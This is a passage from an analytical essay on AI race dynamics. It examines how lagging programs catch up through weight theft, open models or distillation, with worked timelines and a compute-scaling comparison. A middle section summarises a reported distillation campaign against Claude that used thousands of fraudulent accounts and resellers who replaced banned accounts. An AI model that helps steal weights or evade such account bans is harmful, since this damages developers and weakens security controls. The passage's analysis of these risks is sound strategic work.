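The race example assumes that every program must reach the threshold on its own. A program that has fallen behind can instead steal the leader's model weights, download an open model or train on the leader's outputs. Each of these limits how far ahead the leader can get.

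Suppose X can steal a copy of Y's finished model and have it running four months after Y crosses the threshold. If Y has delayed X by 19 months, X would reach the threshold in month 43 by its own work, but in month 34 with the stolen model, four months behind Y. Even a ten-year delay would leave X only four months behind, so a delay can act as a removal only if copying also takes longer than the decisive margin.

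The weakest program can gain more by stealing the leader's model than by attacking the leader. If Z steals X's finished model and needs four months to use it, Z reaches the threshold in month 28, two months before Y. Delaying X would at best have cut Z's gap with the leader to 12 months. A third power with good spies and enough chips may therefore prefer to let the leader continue.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that AI companies could prevent such a theft. Experts generally placed the companies at level two or three on a five-level security scale, where level five would stop the most capable states. Reaching level four or five would take much longer than a few months.

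In 2026 the best open models were some months behind the leading closed ones. The Cipher Brief reports that DeepSeek acknowledged a gap of three to six months when it released its V4 model. As long as developers keep publishing models this good, a country that has lost its own AI program can download one, without needing spies, and start again from there. But a developer that believed it was close to a decisive lead would have a strong reason to stop publishing.

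Distillation is a third way to copy. A developer sends many questions to a more capable model and trains its own model on the answers. Companies do this legitimately with their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accused three Chinese companies of doing it to Claude, using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges.

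MiniMax was responsible for over 13 million of these exchanges, Moonshot over 3.4 million and DeepSeek over 150,000. They focused on skills such as coding and using software tools. DeepSeek also had Claude grade answers and write out the reasoning behind them, both useful for training. When Anthropic banned accounts, the services that resold access replaced them, and one service ran more than 20,000 accounts at once.

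Anthropic says that it released a new model while MiniMax was still collecting data, and that MiniMax redirected nearly half its requests to that model within 24 hours. A follower that copies this way can start learning from the leader's latest work without waiting for its old project to finish.

These accusations come from one company, Anthropic, which competes with the companies it accuses and supports stricter chip controls. It did not publish a measurement of how much the Chinese models improved. Its claim that their progress depended significantly on American models is plausible, but the number of exchanges alone cannot prove it.

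A rough calculation suggests that distillation could not have accounted for most of the follower's progress. If each reply contained 2,000 tokens (words or parts of words), 16 million replies would contain 32 billion. The main training run for a large model uses more than ten trillion, so the replies would add about a third of 1 percent. Such data can be unusually valuable because it teaches exactly the skills the follower lacks, but the follower still needs a capable model to train on it and the chips to do the training.

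Distillation also stops working if the leader keeps its best model to itself. A government project that sells no access gives its rivals no answers to train on. They would have to rely on theft or on older models that the public can use.

### Why copies need compute

Compute limits what a program can do with any of these copies. Hendrycks and colleagues expect a state's power to depend on how many chips it has as well as on the quality of its models. If the leader can run 10,000 copies of an AI researcher and the thief can run only 1,000 copies of the same model, the leader's research team is ten times as large.

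The same is true of stolen training methods. Cunningham and colleagues compare two simple rules for how algorithms and training compute might combine. In the first, a program's capability is A × T, where A is the quality of its algorithms and T is its training compute. In the second, which they give as an extreme case, capability is min(A, T) × T, so better algorithms are useless without enough compute to exploit them. Suppose the leader has A = 100 and T = 100, which gives it a capability of 10,000 under both rules. A rival that steals all the leader's algorithms but has only a tenth of its compute gets 1,000 under the first rule and 100 under the second.

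They cite evidence that recent algorithmic progress has helped large training runs more than small ones, so the truth probably lies between these two cases. If so, a program that has lost most of its chips cannot recover its position by copying the leader's methods alone. Copying the leader's finished weights helps more, because the leader has already done the training, but the weights soon go out of date if the leader is still improving.

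Suppose a rival steals the leader's model just after the leader has automated its research, so the two start level. Each month the leader then makes as much progress as used to take ten months, while the thief, with fewer chips, makes only five months' worth. The gap grows by five months every month, so after a year the thief is 60 months behind at the old pace. If a 60-month lead is enough for dominance, the theft has delayed dominance by a year, and the thief must steal again before the year is over to delay it further.
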